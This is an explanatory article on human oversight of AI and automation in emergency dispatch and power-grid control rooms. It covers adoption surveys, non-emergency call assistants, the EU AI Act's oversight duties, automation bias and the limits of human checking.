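# Human oversight of automated decisions in emergency dispatch and critical infrastructure

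## What dispatchers and control-room operators decide, and what software now decides for them

Human oversight of an automated system is a person's ability to understand, question, change or stop what the system proposes or does. It matters in emergency dispatch centres, which answer calls for help and send police, fire crews and ambulances; in the control rooms of power grids and other infrastructure; and in emergency operations centres, where officials from many agencies meet when a flood or wildfire is too large for the ordinary services. Software in these places has long sorted incoming information. Increasingly it also ranks cases, recommends actions or acts unless somebody stops it, while a person remains formally responsible for the result. That person's ability to deal with a wrong output depends above all on what appears on the screen and how much time is left to act.

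### One emergency call

Ramos, in *Governing AI in emergency communications*, describes a routine for US 911 calls that has hardly changed since the 1980s. A person answers, types what the caller reports into a computer, sets a priority and dispatches responders. In a large centre, a call taker handles the conversation and a dispatcher handles the crews. But 30% of US centres have two positions or fewer, and 70% have five or fewer, according to Brian Tegtmeyer, coordinator of the federal National 911 Program, in Police1's *When everyone can talk but no one has the same picture*. In a small centre, one person may be questioning a caller while talking to an ambulance crew on the radio.

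The call first joins a queue, and in understaffed centres the wait can be long. Hundreds of thousands of callers a year are left on hold, according to Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is in the throes of its own emergency* (2026). Once the call taker picks up, software can transcribe the conversation live and translate it if needed. The transcript may become the record that everyone else reads, so although neither function looks like a decision, an error that turns "fifteen" into "fifty" in an address could send responders to the wrong house.

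The call taker next locates the caller, because an ambulance crew needs an address more than a diagnosis. The phone network supplies an estimated position, which the call taker checks against what the caller says. Next Generation 911, which replaces the old telephone-based system and can also carry text, images and video, should improve the estimate, though Tegtmeyer told Police1 that its rollout remains uneven.

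Then the call taker classifies the problem, usually with scripted questions such as "Is he awake?" and "Is he breathing normally?" Chris Lombard, who chairs the communications committee of the International Association of Fire Chiefs, described this stage to Police1 as a race for the minimum information needed to dispatch. Police need to know about threats to officers, while fire and ambulance services need enough to pick the right resources. Software can process the same audio and raise an alert when the words and sounds resemble those of earlier cardiac arrest calls. Some analysis of medical calls is already routine. Seattle's fire department applied AI to medical 911 calls for more than two years without disclosing it, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). Such analysis can be used to review calls afterwards or to raise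 alerts during them, but only an alert can affect what happens to the father in the kitchen.

The classification normally carries a default priority, but this is little help on a busy night, when a dozen patients with the same priority are waiting for three ambulances. Risk-ranking software estimates each patient's chance of a bad outcome from their age, the answers to the scripted questions and whatever else the record contains, then lists the patients with the highest risk first. Operators don't have to accept this order, but it is still a recommendation, which means any output that indicates what the operator should do or whom to serve first, including an alert or a proposed setting.

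Dispatchers rely on computer-aided dispatch, the program that stores incident records and tracks crews, to choose which vehicle to send. It can rank suitable units by estimated travel time and recommend the top one. The dispatcher may know something that isn't in the program, such as that a bridge has just closed or that sending this ambulance would leave a district with none. If she sends a different unit, her decision is an override, meaning one that departs from the machine's recommendation.

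The call may continue after the ambulance leaves. The daughter may mention that her father has taken pills, or that there is a smell of gas. Lombard pointed out that a freeway crash, a shooting or a house fire can bring 20 or 30 calls, and a later caller may have a better description or a second location when the first units are already moving. Software can flag calls that seem to concern the same incident, and the dispatcher can add a crew, redirect one or send a warning. But Tegtmeyer noted that new details typed into the dispatch program do not always reach the people in the vehicles. A dispatcher working alone cannot reconcile and rebroadcast all of them.

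Each step uses the output of the one before, so a wrong word in the transcript can lead to a wrong classification and then a low ranking. The dispatcher who looks at the ranking sees only a number. Cottrell and Hsiung, in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave of public safety*, worry that a poorly trained dispatcher who works with AI triage or transcription may be putting bad data into systems the whole agency has begun to rely on. The software can also put its own bad data into those systems.

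### One disturbance on the grid

Unlike emergency dispatchers, power-grid operators have no caller to describe the problem. Suppose two parallel transmission lines each carry 450 megawatts from a region with spare generation to a city. Each can carry 700 megawatts indefinitely, or 950 for twenty minutes before it overheats. (The numbers are invented, but the distinction between a continuous and a short-term limit is standard.) A tree falls on one line, and protective relays disconnect it within a fraction of a second, before anyone in the control room could know what happened. Almost all the flow moves to the other line, which now carries about 900 megawatts, so the operator has twenty minutes to reduce it.

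The operator first sees alarms for open breakers, a line above its continuous limit, and low voltages at several substations, followed by many secondary messages from equipment reacting to the change. Alarm-filtering software suppresses repeats and groups the messages by probable cause, which saves a great deal of reading. But the filtering relies on a judgement about which messages do not matter, and a suppressed message may be the clue that two things have failed.

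Diagnosis means working out what happened and what could happen next. A program called a state estimator uses the available measurements to estimate the most likely flows and voltages across the whole network, including places without a working meter. Another program then simulates the loss of each remaining line or generator in turn and ranks these losses by the damage they would do. The operator compares the estimate with the alarms and, if they disagree, calls a substation or a neighbouring control room.

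In this case, the operator could raise generation near the city by a little over 200 megawatts and lower it at the far end by the same amount. The operator could also change the connections inside a substation so that power takes another route. This costs less but is harder to work out, because there are very many possible combinations and some of them overload a different line. Software such as GridOptions can search these combinations and propose a few. The operator picks one, checks it in simulation and sends the command.

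Finally, the grid operator checks that the breaker has moved and that the flow has dropped below 700 megawatts, then reruns the simulation of further failures, since the grid's new state has its own weak points. The operator learns within minutes whether the action relieved the line. A dispatcher rarely gets feedback that quickly, and may never learn what happened to a patient they left at the bottom of the list.

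Emergency operations centres coordinate agencies and resources over hours or days, rather than answering 911 calls or switching breakers. While police look for a threat and paramedics plan patient care, emergency managers are thinking about the next operational period, according to Police1. They decide where to open a shelter, which county gets the pumps first and when to tell people to leave. They usually have time to ask a colleague about a doubtful recommendation. Their greater difficulty is getting everyone to work from the same facts. Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025) report in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* that separate systems and procedures leave large gaps in how agencies share data and allocate resources.

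### Degrees of automation

The tools in these workflows differ in how much of a decision they take over. Some sort information, others rank and recommend options, and the most automated act unless someone stops them.

| Degree of automation | In dispatch | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting information | Transcribing a call into the incident record | Grouping a burst of alarms under one probable cause |
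| Ranking | Ordering waiting patients by estimated risk | Ordering possible further failures by the damage they would do |
| Recommending one action | Proposing the ambulance with the shortest travel time | Proposing a switching action that relieves an overloaded line |
| Acting unless stopped | Answering a non-emergency caller and closing the call | Adjusting generator output every few seconds to hold the frequency steady |

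One product can belong in several rows of the table. An assistant that answers a non-emergency line sorts information when it transfers a caller with a summary, and acts when it resolves the call itself. The phrase "unless stopped" also doesn't specify who can stop the software. On the grid, an operator can suspend the automatic adjustment of generators. On an automated telephone line, the person best placed to stop the software is often the caller, who can ask for a human being but may be confused, frightened or very young. The relays that disconnected the damaged line fall outside the table because they finish before anyone could intervene, so engineers oversee them by choosing their settings beforehand.

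### Ways to go wrong with a machine

Automation researchers use a few terms for the errors that arise in this work. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when a dispatcher sends the proposed ambulance to the wrong address or a grid operator accepts a switching action that overloads another line. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A false alert is a warning about a condition that is not present, such as a cardiac-arrest alert for a caller having a panic attack.

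An omission error can go unnoticed, as a hypothetical call shows. A man who does not want to make a fuss rings the sheriff's non-emergency number, and an AI assistant answers. He asks which pharmacy is open late and mentions that his jaw and left arm have been aching since dinner. The assistant treats this as a request for information, texts him a link and ends the call. Nothing reaches the 911 queue, so no dispatcher sends an ambulance, though every dispatcher on the shift may have worked flawlessly.

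Two other terms describe how a person relies on automation. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the other available evidence warrants. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. For example, when a voltage reading contradicts the software's diagnosis, a grid operator who sees the reading but dismisses it because the software disagrees is showing automation bias. An operator who never opens the page with the reading may be complacent, but only if the check was worth making, and nobody can judge that without some idea of how often the system is wrong.

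Neither term fits the dispatchers in the pharmacy call, because they had nothing to weigh or check. One of them might fit the centre, since a manager who never samples the calls that the assistant has closed is checking less than the stakes require.

Compliance, the share of recommendations that operators follow, is easy to misread because it counts wrong recommendations as well as right ones. If a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases and dispatchers follow it in 98, they override only two recommendations. They therefore follow at least eight of the ten wrong ones, and all ten if both overrides were of correct advice.

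Fatigue means a reduced capacity to work caused by lost sleep, time of day, long hours or sustained load. These causes can coincide on one night shift, but they can also occur separately, as when a rested dispatcher is overloaded, so it matters which of them a study measured.

### What centres had installed by the end of 2026

The broadest adoption figure comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, which found that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

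The 42% refers to centres, but the 740 respondents are individuals, and several may work at the same centre. Unless the analysts corrected for this, the sample tilts towards large centres, which employ more people and probably have more money for software. "Using, piloting or evaluating" also groups centres that run AI on every shift with centres that have only seen a few demonstrations. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026), published a day later, credits the research to APCO International, a professional association for public safety communications, and RapidSOS, a technology supplier to 911 centres. It lists the same three favoured tasks and probably reports the same survey with a looser category. If so, the change in wording raises the share from 42% to two-thirds, because about a quarter of centres are "exploring" AI without "evaluating"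 it.

Neither percentage gives the share of centres with a working tool, which must be below 42% if any centre is still piloting or evaluating one. Cottrell and Hsiung's statement that AI-assisted call handling and automated transcription are becoming standard infrastructure may prove right as a forecast, but on the stricter count 58% of centres were not even evaluating AI. *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025), from the 911 association NENA, announced that an earlier survey by NENA and another supplier, Carbyne, had found growing openness to AI. Openness does not commit a centre to using AI, and both suppliers have an interest in it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (March 2025) is more cautious, describing AI as a decision-support tool that centres are adopting gradually.

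The clearest examples of working tools are on non-emergency lines, which people call about noise complaints, records and lost property. Automating these lines is attractive because they receive so many calls. Non-emergency calls can exceed 60% of the total in some jurisdictions, according to a National 911 Program report cited in Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers*. The same staff often answer both emergency and non-emergency lines.

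The San Diego County sheriff's office receives 1,200 to 1,800 non-emergency calls a day. In March 2026 it put an automated assistant called Hyper on its non-emergency line, Police1 reported. Hyper does not answer 911 calls. It asks why the person is calling, then answers the question, texts a link or transfers the call. It passes callers to a 911 operator if they ask for one, if it classifies the matter as an emergency, such as a crime in progress, or if it cannot tell how to help.

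The office prepared for six months, which took much of one full-time employee's time. Hyper's developers had tens of thousands of recorded calls, which included local place names and dialect. Staff tried to confuse the system and sent its errors back to the company. When corrections became rare, the system took live calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, then a few hours, while staff watched and could intervene. The office left it on around the clock only after it had handled the twelve busiest hours of the day.

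Hyper now answers up to 20% of non-emergency calls, which at the stated volumes would be at most 240 to 360 a day. Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the communications centre, reported that waiting times on the non-emergency line had halved and that 911 calls were also being answered faster, although the office was still collecting data. He also admitted that the system had been poorly explained to dispatchers, some of whom feared they needed the AI's permission before sending a deputy.

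The police department in Sparks, Nevada, received 160,000 calls in 2025, 71% of them non-emergency. Its dispatchers each work a radio channel while answering the phone. An assistant built on Desk Officer now takes every call to the department's non-emergency number, according to Police1, and transfers high-priority or possibly life-threatening calls to a 911 dispatcher. The dispatchers helped write the transfer rules, and the department tested those rules for four months. In its first two weeks, the assistant handled about 1,500 calls, 25% of the non-emergency total, and spent 50 hours on them, or two minutes a call.

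These deployments were prepared more carefully than one might expect, but the results that the two agencies gave cover only calls taken off dispatchers' hands and time saved. Neither agency gave a count of emergencies that the assistant failed to pass on, though Sparks lists correct routing among the things it will monitor over time. San Diego's rule of transferring when in doubt helps only with calls that the software registers as doubtful, so it does not help the man with the aching jaw, whose call looked like a simple question about a pharmacy. Rowley told Police1, "We are not trying to make Hyper a dispatcher," and Hyper does not send responders. But it does carry out the third step of the 911 call above, classification, because it decides without a dispatcher that each call it closes is not an emergency.

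San Jose, Portland and Austin have also deployed virtual agents that answer simple questions and gather information on non-emergency calls, according to Jamison's *Smart dispatching*. Most of that article imagines future dispatch, and its scenes of software sending officers within seconds do not describe any existing centre. In Massachusetts, Westcomm Regional Dispatch was still planning a phased introduction in August 2026, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Common rules lag behind adoption. APCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* announces a working group to write an operational standard for AI in emergency communications centres.

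Emergency operations centres are at an even earlier stage. In spring 2025 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, held exercises for the Department of Homeland Security in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle. The participants, who included emergency managers, firefighters, police and utility staff, spent the day designing tools that did not yet exist, although *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercises as a way to evaluate emerging technologies with practitioners. Participants named the problems that affected them most, watched demonstrations, and then assembled a solution from cards representing what a technology can do, what it looks like and how people control it. They also had to discuss how each invention might be misused or have unintended effects.

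The result was 13 technology profiles, including real-time generation of public warnings, a simulation of how damage in one jurisdiction spreads to the next, and an AI agent for finding grants. The exercises dealt with mitigation, the work of reducing risk before a disaster, rather than with disaster response. They therefore show what emergency managers want from such tools and what they fear, such as inaccuracy and cognitive overload, but not how they would treat a recommendation during an emergency. The follow-up by Barr and colleagues in December 2025 also offers only proposals, mostly for storing, exchanging and checking the data that such tools would need before anyone could rely on them.

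## The view that a person with the power to override is the main safeguard

Most tools that advise dispatchers and grid operators let a person reject the advice, and many regulators and operators treat that person as the main safeguard against a wrong output. Ramos, a Californian police chief, suggests that dispatchers could supervise advanced systems, stepping in when a call is complex or high-risk while software handles routine tasks. The European Union's AI Act adopts a version of this idea and will require the makers and users of some dispatch and infrastructure software to ensure that people can oversee it.

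### What a person can add

Suppose a woman calls 112, the European emergency number, on the first cold evening of October because her father is dizzy and has vomited. Software that listens to the call compares it with thousands of earlier ones and suggests a stomach illness at low priority, which means a wait of about two hours for an ambulance that night. The woman then mentions that her mother has a headache and the dog won't get up. The call taker asks about the heating and learns that someone lit the boiler that afternoon for the first time since spring. She suspects carbon monoxide, tells the family to leave the house, and sends an ambulance and a fire crew with a gas detector.

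The call taker used facts that the assistant could not weigh, because its records describe one patient per call and have no field for a dog. She also noticed that the call had gone beyond what the assistant was built for. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the need for such judgement to early programmed machines, which followed preset rules and depended on people whenever conditions went beyond them. Newer software still has this weakness. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that a system may register high uncertainty and carry on, unless its designers gave it a way to hand the case over.

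Someone must also answer for the decision. Liu and Xu argue that responsibility is clear when people can show that they exercised reasonable control at the critical stage, and becomes less clear when they give up control. They draw on the philosophers de Sio and van den Hoven, who adapted an account of moral responsibility by Fischer and Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons for and against acting, and is their own. The call taker meets both conditions, since the remark about the dog changed her mind and the judgement was hers. A colleague who accepts every proposal because the centre expects it barely meets either. The argument therefore supports giving people real control over decisions much more than it supports just having them sign off.

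Overriding the assistant on this call protects only this family. If a software update has made the assistant misread every call of this kind, a supervisor who can switch it off also protects later callers.

None of this requires people to outperform software on ordinary calls. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. People can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detect and correct individual errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. In the boiler call, the person only has to detect and correct an individual error.

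Liu and Xu would go further and have a human make the final decision in every high-risk task, with AI only in support. The AI Act, however, does not require a person to approve each output of a dispatch system, as long as people can oversee the system effectively while it is running.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists the relevant uses. Point 5(d), in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to prioritise those dispatches, or to triage emergency patients. Point 2, as the Austrian regulator RTR sets it out, covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

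Dispatch software therefore qualifies based on what it does with a call, whereas grid software must be a "safety component", a term that is much harder to define. The European Commission gives examples for dispatch on its *Essential Services* page and for the grid on its *Critical Infrastructure* page.

| What the software does | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies 112 calls by urgency and routes responders | Yes | It evaluates calls and sets dispatch priority |
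| Listens to a call and alerts the call taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | Yes | It helps to classify the call by severity |
| Flags a call still in the queue as life-threatening | Yes | It classifies the call, even though the call taker decides what to do |
| Transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords | No | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
| Interprets weather risks to help position fire crews in advance | Exempt | Analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the result |
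| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports decisions about critical functions |
| Warns a grid control room of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator chooses the response |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |

These examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). This consultation draft is not binding, but it shows how officials read the law. In dispatch, letting a call taker make the final decision does not remove software from the high-risk class, so the assistant in the boiler call is covered. For the grid, the Commission applies almost the opposite reasoning. An outage warning lacks a direct safety function partly because it does not act by itself and only adds to the operator's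 options. A control-room tool can therefore be exempt from the duty to provide for human oversight partly because a human already oversees it.

The grid examples are also hard to reconcile. They treat anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions about grid stability, but not when a human operator checks its results, and a single control-room program could fit both descriptions. Neither list includes software that proposes switching actions, as GridOptions does, so its maker could argue either that it is high-risk or that it is not. The amended Article 6, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. But that test appears among the provisions on regulated products and may not settle whether grid software is high-risk.

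Transcription falls outside point 5(d) altogether, although every later step of a call relies on the transcript. Assistants on non-emergency lines are a further puzzle. Annex III refers to emergency calls, and the man with the aching jaw, who asked which pharmacy was open, had not obviously made one, even though the assistant classified his call by closing it. (San Diego's assistant is outside the Act's territory, but a European centre could install a similar one.)

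Some systems on the Annex III list are not classed as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, can rely on this exemption if the system performs a narrow procedural task, only prepares for a human assessment, improves work that a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment. A system that profiles individuals is never exempt. The provider makes the first judgement about whether a system is exempt and must document it.

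### What the law will require, and from when

Article 14 is addressed mainly to providers. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must either build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to:

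- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Stopping an automated system safely takes more preparation than installing a button. If a supervisor switches off the software that orders a queue of patients, staff still have to prioritise them some other way. For a dispatch centre, a safe stop presumably requires a manual procedure that staff have practised recently enough to use. Reversing a decision also has limits, since changing a priority on the screen does not bring back an ambulance that is already half an hour away.

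Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification and has no equivalent for emergency calls. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. A dispatch centre must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend the system and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must also tell staff and their representatives before it introduces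 the system at work. Such notice might have kept San Diego's dispatchers from fearing that they needed the AI's permission to send a deputy. The centre must also inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, although *Article 26* does not explain how a call taker should do this during an emergency such as a choking.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amended *Article 113* applies that date to the whole part of the Act containing Articles 6, 14 and 26, but the Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, has until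 2 August 2028. A call-listening tool that makes a clinical assessment may belong in that later group, because the Commission's triage examples cover only systems that make no such assessment.

In December 2025, US, Australian and partner agencies issued joint, non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and run physical equipment. An American utility does not break the law merely by disregarding this guidance, but a European utility will face enforceable duties if its software counts as a safety component.

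American 911 centres have even less guidance. APCO's working group has not yet produced its operational standard for AI, and the standard would bind a centre only if a law, a contract or the centre's own policy adopted it. Ramos recommends introducing AI in phases and keeping human judgement at the centre of critical decisions, but that is one chief's opinion. For now, managers in San Diego and Stuttgart are in much the same position on AI-specific oversight rules, except that the manager in Stuttgart has a date when such rules are due to apply.

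### The conditions for effective oversight

A centre could satisfy the wording of these rules and still have nobody able to catch the boiler call. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Union's TechDispatch takes from Sterz and colleagues (2024) four necessary conditions that overseers must meet: the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. TechDispatch treats time for review as something the employer must supply, but time matters enough in dispatch to count as a fifth condition.

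Gaube and colleagues divide **knowledge** into three parts, because people can miss information that is available, or notice it without understanding it. In the boiler call, the information is available if the screen shows that the assistant has used only the father's symptoms and the centre has told its staff that nobody tested the assistant on carbon monoxide. The call taker may still miss a grey line of text under the proposed priority while she is typing an address. If she does see "92% match: stomach illness", she has to know that the figure measures resemblance to earlier calls and doesn't mean that the assistant checked for a faulty boiler and rated it unlikely.

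**Means to intervene.** The call taker needs a control that changes the classification, and the change has to take effect. Liu and Xu argue that when a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must allow the correction and then act on it. If the call taker raises the priority and the ranking software puts the father back at the bottom two minutes later, she has not overridden the decision. She must also be able to add a fire crew, which the assistant never offered.

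How long a check takes depends on what the overseer is checking. The TechDispatch report contrasts confirming that a picture shows someone driving with judging whether it shows an offence. Similarly, a call taker can read back an address in a few seconds, but she needs perhaps another half-minute of questions to judge whether a patient really has a stomach illness. If four calls are waiting, those callers have to wait the extra half-minute too.

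A dispatcher's job description may permit her to overrule the software. The TechDispatch report argues that operators can use such a power only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences from their organisation. Suppose the software rates a suspected gas leak as low priority, but she sends the district's only fire engine anyway and the crew finds no gas. If the centre records this as an unnecessary dispatch but never reviews the low-priority calls in which staff agreed with the software, she will learn that wrongly agreeing with it is safer for her than wrongly overruling it.

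**Intentions.** Even a conscientious call taker can fail this condition. If her manager measures her by average call length, she has a reason to want the call to end. The TechDispatch report cites experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their company's interests before fairness whether or not the company had stated those interests. Neither occupation is much like dispatch, but the finding suggests that employers partly shape an overseer's intentions.

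All five conditions are necessary, so small gaps in each add up. If each held in 90% of such calls, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%. In practice they are probably not independent, because a crowded queue leaves less time and so less chance to notice what is on the screen. If the conditions tend to fail together, the average would be higher than 59%, but the failures would be concentrated on the busiest nights.

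People other than the call taker can also oversee the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual obligations. A quality manager who reviews a month of calls might find three carbon monoxide cases that the assistant classed as stomach illness, and have the provider correct the assistant. The correction would come too late for those three families, but the review does not depend on anyone staying alert at the end of a night shift.

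Adding overseers does not necessarily improve oversight. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting who oversees what in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. A call taker and a dispatcher could easily do the same, since each sees the proposed priority and knows the other has seen it too.

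### Whether a legal duty can create attention

One objection is that no law can make a tired person pay closer attention, and Article 14's provision on automation bias seems especially open to it. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and could try to meet that duty with a paragraph in the manual and a slide in the training course. An inspector can read the manual but cannot observe whether a call taker was aware of the bias during a night shift. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard this requirement will be to enforce. It also finds that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

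Defenders of the law can reply that awareness is only one item on the list, and that most of the others concern things an inspector can check. According to RTR's *Deployer obligations*, providers are responsible for the basic tools of oversight, and deployers must then assign people with the competence, training and authority to use them. After the boiler call, an inspector could find out whether a changed priority stays changed, whether the provider disclosed that it had never tested for carbon monoxide, and whether the centre trained the call taker before giving her the assistant. The inspector would not need to know what she was thinking. Article 14 also directs oversight in particular at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so the provider cannot use her vigilance as a substitute for a system that works.

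This answers the objection about tools and formal authority, but it does less to address time and intentions, where the wording is vague. Article 26 requires "necessary support" without defining it, and lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Other rules limit working hours, and the centre or its regulator would have to introduce any test of whether overseers actually catch errors. Critics expect the duties to become routine approval without such a test. If a call taker had six seconds between the assistant's proposal and the next ringing phone, an inspector could establish that exact figure from the log, but Articles 14 and 26 contain no number to compare it with.

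## The view that human approval is often only a formality

Under the rules just described, a call taker with six seconds before the next call may still count as a trained person with the power to override. Critics think much human approval is a formality of this kind, and they blame how organisations set up the job more than the people who do it. Most of their evidence comes from process plants, cockpits, courts and police departments, so some of it applies to dispatch better than the rest.

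### The hardest cases and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where operators keep flows and temperatures within limits. Bainbridge describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of the work as they can. Operators then do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

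Taking over from automatic control requires skill. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and swung back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong with the process, and automatic control may have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it was too large to correct. They therefore need more skill than on an ordinary day. Some operators seem to have understood this. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

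Dispatchers don't adjust valves, so her argument about knowledge applies to them better. She argued that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need an up-to-date picture of the situation. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

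A dispatcher might accept the program's choice of ambulance for two years before it fails one night with nine crews on the road. She would then have to remember, for the first time in two years, which station covers the valley when the bridge floods. She would also have to work out where the crews are without the map that showed their positions. A colleague who joined after the program arrived may never have learned to do either. Bainbridge similarly worried that automated industrial plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

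Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

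Bainbridge thought there was a more serious problem. A company installs an automatic controller because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", which seems too strong for some of the tools in control rooms today. Checking that a proposal is safe is much easier than checking that it is the best one. A grid operator cannot compare a proposed switching action with every alternative, but can simulate that action and see whether it overloads a line.

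Bainbridge supported her claim that operators lose skill more by argument than by measurement. The studies of process operators compared novices with experts rather than following the same people before and after automation. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to look for ironies that persist. A dispatcher probably loses less skill if the software often leaves her something to do. Bainbridge herself noted that frequent alarms keep operators in practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

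### Three errors in a shift

Even a conscientious dispatcher may catch few errors. Suppose she receives 150 recommendations in a shift, and three of them (2%) are wrong. Rereading the call notes and looking at the map takes 45 seconds per recommendation, so checking all 150 would take about 112 minutes, which she doesn't have. She checks 45 of them (30%) in about 34 minutes and catches 70% of the errors among those.

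If she is as likely to check a wrong recommendation as any other, she catches 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63 errors on average, and about 2.4 of the three get through. In the table, her 34 minutes of checking stay fixed while the error rate or the time per check varies.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Time per check | Errors in the shift | Errors that pass | Minutes of checking per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
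| 0.5% | 45 seconds | 0.75 | 0.6 | 214 |
| 2% | 45 seconds | 3 | 2.4 | 54 |
| 10% | 45 seconds | 15 | 11.9 | 11 |
| 2% | 15 seconds | 3 | 1.1 | 18 |
| 2% | 90 seconds | 3 | 2.7 | 107 |

The share of errors that pass is 79% in each of the first three rows, whatever the error rate, but a lower rate means that the dispatcher finds errors less often. At a 10% error rate, she finds about three a shift and has good reason to keep looking. At 0.5%, she finds about one every six shifts, after more than three and a half hours of checking, and could easily conclude that the checks are pointless.

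She would be partly right, because a better tool would protect callers more than her checks do. If she stopped checking the software with the 0.5% error rate altogether, 0.75 errors would get through per shift, compared with 2.4 when she checks the software with the 2% error rate as carefully as she can.

Faster checks help a great deal if they are equally good. With 15-second checks, she can cover 135 recommendations, and 1.1 errors pass. Even if she caught only half as many of the errors in the recommendations she checked, 2.1 would pass, which is still slightly fewer than 2.4.

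The 34 minutes are partly a management decision. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. But giving the dispatcher the full 112 minutes would delay the calls she answers later. Bainbridge mentioned a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer.

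### Oversight as permission to use a bad tool

A centre that knew these figures might decide not to install the software. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that oversight rules make it easier to install such software without finding out such figures. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven, including the proposal that became the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement.

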